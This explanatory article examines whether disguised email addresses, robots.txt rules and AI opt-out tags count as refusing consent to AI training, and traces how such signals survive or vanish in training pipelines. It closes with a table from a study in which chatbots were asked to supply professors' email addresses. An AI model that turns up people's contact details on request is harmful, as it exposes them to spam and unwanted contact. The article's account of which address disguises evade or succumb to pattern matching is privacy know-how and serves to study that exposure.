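# Whether informal anti-scraping measures count as refusing consent to AI training

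## How web pages become training data and who can refuse

Developers of large language models and image generators take much of their training data from the public web. Training adjusts a model's parameters using collected data, while grounding fetches a page for the model to use as it answers. People who publish online can show in several ways that they do not want machines to take their pages. Some use a robots.txt file at the root of a site to list the paths that named programs may request. Others put up a paywall, add a sentence to their terms of service, or spell out an email address so that spammers' software cannot collect it. Lawyers, web engineers and AI developers disagree about which of these measures count as refusing AI training.

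Suppose a retired teacher keeps a personal homepage with an essay and a contact line that reads "name [at] site [dot] org". She wrote the address that way years ago to avoid spam. The site has no robots.txt file or terms of service and does not mention AI. A crawler (a program that automatically requests and stores web pages) can fetch the essay as easily as a reader can. She has clearly objected to one kind of automated collection, but it is much less clear whether she has objected to AI training.

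Most sites, like hers, have no training opt-out. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million reachable Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites and found an opt-out on between 0.70% and 3.82% of them, depending on the country. The simplest way to add one is very new. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to supporting, by 2027, a few lines in robots.txt that would refuse training by all crawlers at once. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the proposal is one engineer's draft with no formal standing as an internet standard, though the four companies' backing could make it one in practice.

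### From the request to the training run

A crawler that follows the usual convention first fetches robots.txt, looks for a rule addressed to its own name (its user agent), and then requests the pages it is allowed to fetch. A developer can learn more about the publisher's wishes at this stage than at any later point, because robots.txt is available, the server can demand a login, the page's code may contain a tag against AI use, and the page links to the terms of service.

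The crawler often belongs to somebody other than the AI developer. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, has copied the public web since 2008 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl (2025) says it adds several billion pages a month. Publishers send their objections to the foundation, but many people who download the archive never hear of them, so the foundation began publishing a list of the legal requests it had received. The dispute has continued, and in June 2026 a trade body for American publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected content and remove what it already held (Tobitt, 2026). Its letter also questioned whether the foundation complies with opt-outs. Common Crawl maintains that it honours legitimate requests.

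The archive stores the raw exchange between crawler and server, so a copy of the robots.txt file can survive there. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes setting those records aside for later filtering. Few signals survive the next step, text extraction, in which software reduces the page's code to readable prose. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for instance, describes a pipeline that strips out menus and boilerplate. Extraction removes any tag in the page's code, and probably a footer link to the terms of service too. The robots.txt file is also missing from the extracted text, because it was never part of the page. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, a record of a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) note that anyone who copies content to a new site has to carry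 the preferences over separately.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the remaining steps unusually fully for a recent language model. Its developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They dropped spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. None of the filters they list for this material concerns permission. Common Crawl's own crawler had checked robots.txt when it fetched each page, and the developers relied on that. (For academic PDFs, which they crawled themselves, they followed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls.)

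Removing duplicates then cut the pool to 9.7 billion documents, a step that can completely separate a text from its publisher. When near-identical documents appeared on several domains, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. If someone had reposted the teacher's essay under a different header, the surviving copy could be the repost, from a site whose owner permits everything. The developers also cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the pool, keeping at least one occurrence of each. A long standard paragraph against AI use, pasted into the footer of a thousand pages, would mostly disappear. After the developers sorted the documents by topic and quality, Common Crawl pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in the main training mix.

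The Olmo 3 web data stop at the end of 2024, so a publisher who objected in 2025 was too late unless somebody went back to check. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, did this. *Apertus* (2025) describes how they took the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text and fetched the robots.txt files available in January 2025. Wherever a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that domain's material from 2013 to 2024. They lost about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their non-English tokens. This modest loss suggests that losing track of refusals is largely a choice about how to build the pipeline. But they treated data as usable where they found no file, and a small homepage like the teacher's would probably not have made either list, so the essay would have stayed in.

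In a photographer's suit against the publisher of an image dataset, a German court distinguished between creating a dataset, training a model on it and using the trained model. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* concludes from this distinction that developers should check for refusals when they train a model. Spawning was promoting its own software for doing so. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, reports that the company apparently ceased operating in summer 2025 and that its "Do Not Train" registry shut down with it, which shows the risk of relying on a single company.

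Curators of image datasets often publish only a list of links and leave each user to download the pictures again. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined one such dataset, CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion image-text pairs drawn from Common Crawl. In a small English subset, they found roughly 314,000 samples on hosts that now bar Common Crawl's crawler completely. They suspect that those owners objected after Common Crawl had recorded their pages. The list still sends users to these sites, and the rules do not apply to the downloading software because, by default, it does not identify itself as any of the barred crawlers.

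Refusing consent after training is over has almost no effect. As Nottingham and Krishnan explain, a model uses all its parameters for every task, and nobody can isolate one page's contribution and turn it off for particular uses, such as military ones. Developers also buy data from other collectors, so not all training text comes from a crawl.

### The operator, the author and the person described

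Three people might want to refuse, and the law and the technology treat them differently. The site operator controls the server and therefore robots.txt. The author, or whoever else holds the copyright, has rights in the text. The person whose details appear in the text may have neither control of the server nor rights in the text. A teacher who publishes an essay about their own life on their own homepage is all three, but if the essay also describes a former pupil, that pupil might want to refuse too.

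If she moves the essay to a blogging platform, the company that runs it becomes the operator. Nottingham and Krishnan summarise a workshop where participants complained that administrators of large platforms may not let authors express their preferences fully, or at all. Keller objects that site operators are often not rightsholders, so letting them set terms for all reuse can give them more control than copyright does.

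Even a clear opt-out may come from someone the page's author has never dealt with. Lawenda matched robots.txt files against the templates of hosting and shop platforms and traced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs to a vendor's default. The largest single source was Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Between early August and mid-September 2026, a line refusing training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops, apparently through one software release, and that template now produces 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list. Settings that are on by default reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, compared with at most 2.1% for settings that owners have to switch on. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The shopkeepers may well agree with the choice, but there is no way to tell from the data.

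Copies cause the opposite problem, in which an author has objected but the objection does not carry over to the copied text. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, distinguishes location-based signals, which cover whatever is at a given web address, from unit-based signals, which are embedded in the work as metadata. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, argues that neither kind stays with a work when it is copied. Authors cannot edit robots.txt on sites that repost them, the platform X removes metadata from uploaded images, and plain text cannot hold metadata. Newton-Rex campaigns against opt-out schemes, but the workshop's engineers agree with him on this point.

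A person described on a web page has the weakest position, because nobody asks her and she controls no file where she could refuse. Any protection she gets comes from the developer's filters. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but the patterns it used to find them may well miss an email address written with "[at]". For PDFs, the *Olmo 3* developers asked whether a document was of a type "intended for public dissemination". They kept a conference paper that names its author and her employer but removed a bank statement with the same two facts. The rule is sensible, but it is based on the developer's guess about what people expect, not on anything the person did.

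### Consent, refusal and silence

Consent is permission for a particular use from someone entitled to give it, and refusal is an expression that one is unwilling to allow that use. Most web pages express neither. Lee and colleagues count consent as obtained when a user retrieves data in the way the host or owner accepts. Under their definition, someone who copies material against a site's written terms lacks consent, even if the material has no registered copyright.

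When someone has neither agreed nor objected to AI training, whether a developer may use their work depends on the default rule. Under opt-in, a developer may use a work only if someone has agreed. Under opt-out, a developer may use it unless someone has objected. Whether the teacher's disguised address counts as an objection matters only under opt-out, since under opt-in she doesn't need to object. Copyright ordinarily works as opt-in. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) uses this point to argue against training opt-outs, and also objects that they force people to accept every future use of a model or none. But exceptions to copyright differ between countries, and Keller notes that no default holds worldwide.

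Silence seems to be poor evidence of whether people consent to AI training or object to it. Newton-Rex notes that only 10% of the music library AudioSparx's members opted out of a training deal when given the choice, while 95% of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers polled in Australia and New Zealand wanted AI developers to ask permission first. These were different groups answering different questions, so the gap between the figures doesn't show how many people stay silent despite objecting. Some people do seem to stay silent because they don't know how to refuse. In the survey for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), 59% of 203 professional artists had never heard of robots.txt. Others stay silent deliberately, and Lawenda suggests that owners of small sites may leave them open because they want AI search tools to find them.

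### Two scales and three questions

Publishers' signals about scraping can be formal or informal. A formal signal uses a published syntax that software can act on without interpreting prose, while an informal one requires a person to infer what the publisher wanted. Signals can also be notices, which only express the publisher's wishes, or barriers, which block a request unless the visitor meets some condition.

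| Signal | Formal or informal | Notice or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule naming an AI crawler | Formal | Notice |
| "noai" tag in a page's code | In between: machine-readable, never standardised | Notice |
| Terms of service that forbid scraping | Informal | Notice |
| Watermark on an image | Informal | Notice |
| Disguised email address | Informal | Weak barrier around one line of the page |
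| Login or paywall | Informal about training, since it states only a condition of access | Barrier |

The "noai" tag originated in a 2022 policy of the art site DeviantArt. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists it as informal but in use. Terms of service are common on big sites and tend to be vague. In Lee and colleagues' sample, about 60% of images from the top 50 domains came from hosts whose terms prohibit scraping, nearly all without mentioning AI. Unlike the tag and the terms, a disguised email address does obstruct a machine, but only one collecting addresses, and the essay beside it is as easy to scrape as before.

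People who argue about these signals often confuse whether a signal is legally binding, whether a decent developer should heed it regardless of the law, and whether software can detect it. Software can easily detect a robots.txt rule, but the rule's legal force depends on the country. Watermarks are harder for software to detect, even though anyone can see them. Lee and colleagues estimate that 9% to 13% of CommonPool images have watermarks. They tested four detection methods on 955 of the dataset's images, and about half the images flagged by even the most precise method had no watermark. A developer who wanted to respect watermarks could not yet have relied on those tools to find them.

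The teacher's "[at]" is easy to find with a short search pattern. That answers the third question but not the other two, because the brackets are evidence only that she did not want spam.

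## robots.txt and the opt-out tags: how a machine reads a refusal

If the teacher wanted to object in a form that software can act on, she would probably start with robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the convention in 1994 so that site owners could steer crawlers. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. Koster's rules cover which pages a crawler may request, but publishers now want a say in what happens to a page afterwards, and this mismatch causes much of the confusion about AI opt-outs.

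### How the protocol works

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more `User-agent` lines that name crawlers, followed by `Allow` and `Disallow` lines that each give the start of a path on the site. Under the IETF's specification, a crawler looks for groups that carry its own name and combines them if there are several. If it finds none, it follows the group addressed to `*`, the wildcard. If the file has no wildcard group either, the crawler may request anything.

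The crawler then compares the address it is about to fetch with every rule in its group. The longest matching rule applies, regardless of order, and `Allow` takes precedence in a tie. Within a path, `*` stands for any string of characters and `$` marks the end of the address, so `Disallow: /*.pdf$` covers every address on the site that ends in `.pdf`.

If the server reports that robots.txt doesn't exist, as the teacher's does now, a crawler may fetch the whole site. If the server returns a server error instead, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. A crawler should not normally use a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take about a day to reach it.

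The specification says that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, but that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". The file gives notice but doesn't block access. Listing a private folder in it also shows everyone where the folder is. *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for web developers from specification.website, advises site owners to keep members-only pages behind a login.

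日高 (2026) points out in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* that the protocol also has no field for the purpose of a visit. AI companies have worked around this by assigning meanings to particular crawler names. OpenAI, for example, tells publishers in its documentation that blocking GPTBot signals that they don't want their content used to train its foundation models. That meaning comes from OpenAI's promise and doesn't carry over to any other company.

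Google separates crawling from use in a similar way. A rule for Googlebot, its search crawler, governs what Google may fetch. To keep pages out of Gemini training, a publisher has to add another rule under a different name. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a plain-language objection in robots.txt does nothing, because Google's parser drops lines it doesn't recognise.

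### One file, three readers

Suppose the teacher writes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /essays/
Allow: /essays/sample.html
```

Three crawlers that obey robots.txt visit a website: Googlebot, GPTBot and NewBot, a training crawler launched last week that the site's owner has never heard of.

| Page | Googlebot | GPTBot | NewBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /essays/school.html | May fetch | May not fetch | May fetch |
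| /essays/sample.html | May fetch | May fetch | May fetch |
| /drafts/memoir.html | May not fetch | May fetch | May not fetch |
| /contact.html | May fetch | May fetch | May fetch |

Googlebot has no group of its own, so it follows the wildcard group and stays out of the drafts. GPTBot has its own group, so it ignores the wildcard group. The teacher presumably wanted to keep every crawler out of her drafts, but she didn't repeat the rule under GPTBot, so GPTBot is allowed to read her unfinished memoir. It is also allowed to read the sample essay, because both of its rules match and the `Allow` path is longer.

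NewBot gets the same access as the search engine. The teacher can't tell it that training is unwelcome, because she doesn't know its name. She could instead write `Disallow: /` under the wildcard and allow only the search crawlers she knows, but this would also shut out any new search engine.

Most publishers who care about AI training therefore keep a long list of user agent names. A monitor run by IPTC (the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news media) tracks 63 AI user agents. OpenAI alone has separate names for its training crawler, its search crawler (OAI-SearchBot) and the fetches it makes when a ChatGPT user asks about a page (ChatGPT-User). Anthropic divides its crawlers the same way. According to specification.website, names change, so old lists go out of date, and each subdomain needs its own file. If a publisher blocks every AI company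 but forgets CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, those companies can still get its pages from Common Crawl's archive. Even a complete list applies only to visits to the site, not to copies that developers get elsewhere.

### Tags that address a use

Several companies and standards groups have developed signals for what a machine may do with a page. Some are in robots.txt, some in the page or the server's response, and some inside the image or video itself.

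The best-known opt-out in robots.txt is Google-Extended. No crawler uses this name, although it looks like a crawler's. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a site uses it to tell Google whether it may use the pages it crawls to train Gemini models and to ground answers in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. Google-Extended doesn't affect Google Search or keep a page out of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, which have a separate opt-out in Google's Search Console. Applebot-Extended does a similar job for Apple's training.

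Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, says its Content Signals express preferences for how content can be used "after it has been accessed". The publisher adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no` to an ordinary robots.txt group. squirrelscan's *Content-Signal in robots.txt* explains the three keys: `search` covers search results and citations by answer engines, `ai-input` covers giving the page to a model while it answers, and `ai-train` covers training and fine-tuning. Under `User-agent: *`, the line applies to every crawler, but it only works with parsers that support it. A publisher can also contradict herself by permitting training on this line while blocking the training crawlers by name, which squirrelscan's software checks for.

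Really Simple Licensing (RSL) also uses robots.txt, where a publisher links to licence terms that can set a price for each purpose. The publisher offers a licence and refuses only those who don't accept its terms.

The "noai" tag goes in a page's code or in the HTTP header, the block of information that a server sends with each file. "noimageai" covers only images. A header can also cover PDFs and photographs, which have no page code. A crawler has to request the page or file before it can find the tag, so the tag can only govern how the content is used. No standards body has defined the tag, so a developer has to guess whether "AI" includes grounding, translation or a spam filter.

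TDMRep, short for TDM Reservation Protocol, is more exact. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* lists three places a publisher can put it: the HTTP header, the page's code, and a file called tdmrep.json in a standard folder on the site. A value of 1 reserves the right to text and data mining, 0 doesn't, and the publisher can link to a policy with terms. The reservation covers far more than AI training, so a linguist counting word frequencies would also need permission. The same guide describes ai.txt, a separate file with rules by file type. Its sponsor, Spawning, has apparently closed.

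A publisher can put the objection inside an image or video file. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt Out Best Practices* (2025) recommends putting a sentence that reserves rights in the Copyright Notice field of every image and video. Software can find that field easily but still has to interpret the sentence. IPTC's photo standard also has a Data Mining field with fixed values, which software can read without interpreting a sentence. C2PA is an industry specification for signed records of a file's origin, and those records can include a similar statement about training and mining.

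| Signal | Where it sits | What it covers | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | A group in robots.txt | Gemini training and grounding | Google |
| Content Signals | A line within a robots.txt group | Search, AI input and training, each separately | Crawlers whose developers have added support |
| RSL | A link from robots.txt to licence terms | Whichever uses the publisher licenses | Crawlers that support the format |
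| noai, noimageai | Page code or HTTP header | "AI", undefined | Crawlers and download tools that choose to look |
| TDMRep | HTTP header, page code or a file on the site | All text and data mining | Data miners who check for reservations |
| IPTC fields | Inside the image or video | Whatever the statement reserves | Software that inspects metadata |
| C2PA statement | A signed record attached to the file | Training and data mining | Software that checks such records |
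| Content-Usage (IETF draft) | HTTP header or robots.txt | Training and search, with more under discussion | Crawlers whose developers follow the draft |

The last column is the hardest to fill in with confidence. *Best Practices on AI opt-out* (Quinn, 2025), a talk by IPTC's managing director, lists "Which solutions are actually respected by AI providers today?" among the problems facing publishers, along with the question of which of the many "standards" to choose. If someone uses only one of these signals, one company may recognize the refusal while the rest miss it.

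### The IETF's attempt at a common vocabulary

The IETF set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to replace this assortment with one system. According to Cooper, the work began partly because the European Union was writing a code of practice for AI developers, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable preferences. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists 7 January 2025 as the charter's effective date and 31 August 2025 as the deadline for the group's specifications. More than a year after that deadline, the group is still revising them.

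The IETF's AI Preferences (aipref) working group has adopted two drafts. The first, by Keller and Thomson, is a vocabulary that defines the uses a publisher can accept or refuse. The second, by Gary Illyes and Martin Thomson, covers how to attach those preferences to content through an HTTP header or robots.txt (listed in *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*). Both methods use a field called `Content-Usage`, with `y` for yes and `n` for no. The abstract of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Thomson, 2026) mentions both restrictions and permissions. Because a publisher can grant permission as well as refuse it, stating no preference is different from either answer.

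The group decided to describe purposes rather than technologies. An IETF update on its work compares a preference about "AI" to a preference about whether someone may process a page with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout, as do translation and accessibility tools, so a publisher who refused all AI would refuse many things she wants. This seems to me a fair criticism of "noai", and it explains why a vocabulary takes so long to write.

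The category names have changed. *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* lists `train-genai` and `ai-use`, while ScrapingBee's more recent guide lists `train-ai` and `search`. A publisher who copied an early example may now have a line that no current draft defines.

Version 08 of the vocabulary, from September 2026, has three categories. Members have mostly settled the definitions of AI training and search, but they still disagree about what a trained model may do with a page when somebody asks it a question. Open Future (2026) describes a meeting in London where several participants objected that an "inference" category covering every use of content by a trained system would be too broad. Some worried that it could interfere with users' rights under exceptions to copyright. For instance, if a reader pastes the teacher's essay into a chatbot and asks for a summary, it isn't obvious that the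 teacher should have a veto. On the IETF's mailing list, members argued in August 2026 over what counts as content "directly provided by the user", and in October over why the drafts protect such uses at all.

### The policy token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, sent the working group a ten-page proposal that avoids the inference dispute by dealing only with training. In Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the publisher writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. Kelley calls this name a policy token. His example looks like this:

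```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

`Disallow` expresses a preference against training and `Allow` a preference for it, so this site's owner objects to training on everything except the press kit. If more than one path matches, the longest applies, as in any other group. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Kelley wanted publishers to be able to set preferences for individual paths without restating their existing rules.

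The design relies on how old software handles unfamiliar names. A parser that doesn't recognize the token treats the group as rules for some unknown bot and skips it. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) explains that some parsers match names loosely, and the double-underscore prefix makes an accidental match unlikely. AIPREF's own attachment draft can express the same preference, but Cooper thinks many crawlers already in use could read Kelley's version sooner.

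Kelley's proposal takes its definition of training from the AIPREF vocabulary, which defines it as using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. This definition does not cover looking up a page to answer a question, classification, or ranking. A company that trained a simple spam filter on the teacher's essay would therefore not be going against her preference.

Under Kelley's rules, a wildcard group never counts as a match for the token. If it did, every `Disallow: /` under the wildcard would count as refusing training, although the site's owner may only have wanted to reduce the load on a server. Worse, many sites have `Allow: /` under the wildcard to show that crawlers are welcome, and that line would count as a preference in favour of AI training. Excluding the wildcard avoids attributing a preference about training to people who wrote their files before the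 token existed.

An ordinary parser that finds no group for a given name falls back on the wildcard, which the draft forbids here. Developers therefore can't just add the token to a list of crawler names and expect existing software to handle it correctly.

A file without the group therefore expresses no preference about training, and Kelley told the mailing list that this was true of every robots.txt file published up to then. The teacher's file above would count as expressing no preference, even though its rules against GPTBot are a clear objection to one company's training crawler. Her objection still binds OpenAI under OpenAI's own rules, but the draft doesn't extend it to companies she didn't name.

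"No preference" is easy to confuse with permission. On 5 November, JF Farny started a thread on the IETF's list about how to distinguish no preference, a default of "allowed" and a preference in favour. The distinction also matters for partial refusals. Ordinary crawling rules let a crawler fetch any path they don't mention, but a publisher who objects to training on one folder doesn't necessarily welcome it elsewhere.

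The token doesn't stop anyone from fetching a page, so a training crawler that respects it may still request the essay. The developer then has to keep track of the preference after text extraction and leave the essay out of the training data. On 6 November, Farny asked the list which party is bound once robots.txt has been read, and for how long.

### What the four companies have promised

| Company | Start | What the token will do there |
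|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Refuse training only, with a separate setting for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuse Gemini training and also grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, unless the site names Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuse "foundational generative AI training", with existing crawler rules still in force |
| Anthropic | Work under way, no date | Refuse training, with no further detail announced |

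Google's version has the broadest effect. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's plan to treat the token as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the file explicitly mentions Google-Extended. Because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, a publisher who objects only to training will also disappear from grounded answers in Gemini. The publisher can add a rule that allows Google-Extended, but that gives up the refusal of training at Google. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training while still allowing grounding.

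Microsoft lets a site refuse training but allow grounding, so that Copilot can still cite its articles, or refuse both. An intermediate setting, `DisallowExtended`, permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Publishers can also set the training preference for a single page, through a tag or header that overrides robots.txt. This could help an author whose blogging platform lets her edit a page's code but not the site's robots.txt, though it would only apply to Microsoft.

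Reports disagree about when Microsoft will retire NoArchive and NoCache, two older tags that it has accepted as AI controls since 2023. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 1 February 2027. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) lists 1 February as the day Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences and 1 March as the deadline for replacing the old tags. Sasson, Rijo and Kessler also give 1 March for the retirement, so Abu-Fadel seems to have confused the two steps.

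Once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard every NoArchive and NoCache tag on that site. A publisher who converts a few pages as a trial could unknowingly remove the old protection from all the others. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027.

The sources also conflict about Anthropic. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that Anthropic is the only company already honouring the token. In his own message to the mailing list, Kelley said only that the company "has already started implementing support for this draft" and that support across its services would take time. His wording is the better evidence, and specification.website also lists no company as having announced live support.

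OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* leaves the most questions unanswered. The company promises details later, but it hasn't explained whether "foundational" training excludes some kinds of fine-tuning. It also hasn't settled what happens if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot. Sasson advises keeping the two consistent for now. Meta has not committed to the token, although a spokesman said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

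### Objections to the token

Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, told the trade publication Digiday that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. The dates support him, since the working group received the draft on the day the companies announced their plans, and any discussion there started after the commitments. Cooper adds that anyone can submit an individual draft, and more than 1,000 are submitted each year. The group could still change Kelley's proposal or fold it into the attachment draft. But if thousands of sites have already copied the line into their files, its meaning will be hard to change.

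Springer also objects that training remains permitted unless a publisher opts out. This reads more into the draft than its wording requires. Kelley's rule is only that a publisher's silence expresses no preference, and the law and the developer's own policy determine whether the developer may train on the page. But Springer is right about the likely effect, because a developer who already trains on such pages has no reason to stop.

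Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing" because, as Abu-Fadel reports, the four companies haven't promised to avoid material bought from other scrapers or taken from Common Crawl. This is probably the most serious weakness. A promise to check the original site's preference before training, as the Apertus developers did with robots.txt, would largely answer his objection. Bannister still thinks the token is worth adding, as one more control among the many that publishers have to manage.

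Cooper notes that the token has no setting for search, even though the companies backing it dominate web search and could have used the mostly agreed definition of search in the AIPREF vocabulary. With that setting, publishers could have written "search yes, training no" in one place. She also argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, and some licensing deals now cover real-time retrieval, which Kelley's draft doesn't address.

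One line therefore won't keep the teacher's essay out of AI answers. The token would keep it out of answers in Gemini Apps, but only because Google interprets the token that way. At Microsoft she would need the separate grounding setting, and at OpenAI she would still have to write rules naming OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User.

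## Disguised email addresses and other obfuscated contact details

The teacher's site has none of these rules or tags, only the disguised email address in her contact line.

Spammers build mailing lists with harvesters, programs that fetch a page's code and search it for a run of characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. Obfuscation breaks that pattern but leaves the address readable to people. The simplest way is to replace the symbols with words. A publisher can also show the address as a picture, or send the browser a script that assembles it once the page has loaded. Cloudflare's *Email Address Obfuscation* describes a service that replaces every visible address on a site with an encoded link and adds a small script that decodes it for visitors.

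These methods used to work fairly well. Amsalem and Berger's *Deobfuscating Academic Email Addresses* cites a large study by Hohlfeld and colleagues, which found that harvesters easily collected plain addresses but had much less success with addresses spelled out in words or built by a script.

Disguised addresses are still common, at least among computer scientists. *Beyond "[at]"* (Huang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined how 17,712 scholars present their addresses online. It found that 53.8% show the address plainly and 23.5% substitute some of its characters, mostly by writing "at" and "dot" with or without brackets. For another 18.6%, the address is in the page's code or appears only after a script runs. The remaining 4.1% describe it, for example as "my last name at example.edu". A few write it as a formula, and some insert extra words so that anyone who copies it gets the wrong address. Ordinary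 homepage owners probably put less effort into disguising their addresses.

### Disguises that nobody chose

Cloudflare turns its feature on automatically when a customer signs up, so a site owner who never opens the security settings may not know that harvesters and visitors see different things. Plugins can have the same effect. *Email Obfuscator*, an add-on for the Drupal publishing system, rewrites the addresses it finds across a site, "helping to prevent email scraping and reduce spam". Once an administrator installs it, it disguises the addresses on everyone's pages, including those written by other people.

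Huang and colleagues found Cloudflare's protection on the pages of 547 scholars at 112 institutions, and obfuscation plugins on the pages of another 172. Two scholars whose pages are on the same host present their addresses in the same broad way 67.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for two scholars at the same institution but on different hosts, which is almost the same as for two scholars picked at random. People with similar habits may choose similar hosts, which could explain this correlation, but shared templates are the more likely explanation for most university profile pages.

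Some addresses are hard for a machine to find even though nobody meant to hide them. Among the scholars whose addresses depend on code, 38.6% have an "Email" link or icon with the address behind it. Huang and colleagues warn that ordinary page mechanisms like this don't show an intention to hide anything. Darous (2026), an engineer at the French data protection authority (CNIL), similarly notes in *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* that many sites now load their content through JavaScript, which hides it from the simplest scrapers as a side effect.

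A developer can't infer much about consent from the fact that software has trouble reading an address. A hand-typed "[at]" is better evidence because somebody had to decide to write it, but that person may have been the template's designer.

### One address in a training pipeline

Suppose Jane's homepage contains the line "jane [at] example [dot] edu", and Common Crawl copies the page. Text extraction keeps the line because it is part of the visible prose. The text may then go through a filter for personal data, like the one the Apertus developers used to replace email addresses with neutral markers. Such filters usually rely on regular expressions, which describe the shape of the text to find. A regular expression for email addresses matches an @ sign between two unbroken strings of characters. Jane's line contains spaces and has no @ sign, so the filter leaves it in.

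The privacy filter would have removed Jane's address if she had written it as jane.smith@example.edu. It misses the disguised version because it searches for the same pattern as a harvester, so it protects Jane less than a colleague who didn't disguise her address.

Other disguises turn out differently. For a pipeline that stores the page without running its scripts, keeps only the text and masks anything shaped like an email address, the results should be roughly these:

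| How the page presents the address | What text extraction leaves | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The full address | Masks it |
| "[at]" and "[dot]" | The disguised address | Misses it |
| "My last name at example.edu" | The description | Misses it |
| Picture | Nothing, unless the page also has a text description | Has nothing to mask |
| Assembled by a script | Usually nothing | Has nothing to mask |
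| Cloudflare's encoding | A placeholder such as "[email protected]" | Has nothing to mask |
| Drupal plugin's hidden filler text | Possibly a garbled address | Probably misses it |

Only disguises written in words reliably reach the training data in usable form. Jane would have been better off if Cloudflare had hidden her address automatically.

Huang and colleagues estimate that harvesters searching for plain addresses would find those of 52.1% of scholars, and that adding a list of common substitutions would raise this to 75.3%. They based these estimates on labels for each address and did not run separate programs. A training filter would face a different mix, because extraction discards many of the addresses that depend on code. The 23-point difference still fairly indicates how many people write their address in a way that a basic filter would miss and a slightly better one would catch.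 The better filter would make some mistakes, since "at" and "dot" are also ordinary words.

Of the 8,186 scholars whose main presentation of their email address wasn't plain text, 509 had the same address in plain text on another page or in a PDF. A basic filter would mask the plain copy but could miss the disguised one.

If Jane's line stays in the training data, a model might memorise it. Amsalem and Berger cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that language models can reproduce email addresses from their training data, even ones that appeared there only once. A model can also learn patterns that don't depend on Jane's page, such as that people at example.edu use their first names as addresses. It could then guess the address of someone whose details were never in the data. Masking Jane's line would stop the model from memorising it from that page, but wouldn't prevent such guesses.

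### How well language models recover addresses

Amsalem and Berger tested this directly in a work-in-progress paper for a workshop at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They chose the 100 professors who had appeared most often at two leading security conferences since 2020 and found each person's real email address by hand. They then asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the addresses. For each professor, they queried each chatbot five times with only the name and five times with the code of the professor's homepage attached.

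| Chatbot | Correct, wrong and refused, from the name alone | Correct, wrong and refused, with the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 395, 82, 23 | 403, 96, 1 |
| ChatGPT | 156, 9, 335 | 443, 46, 11 |
| Claude | 46, 2, 452 | 376, 118, 6 |

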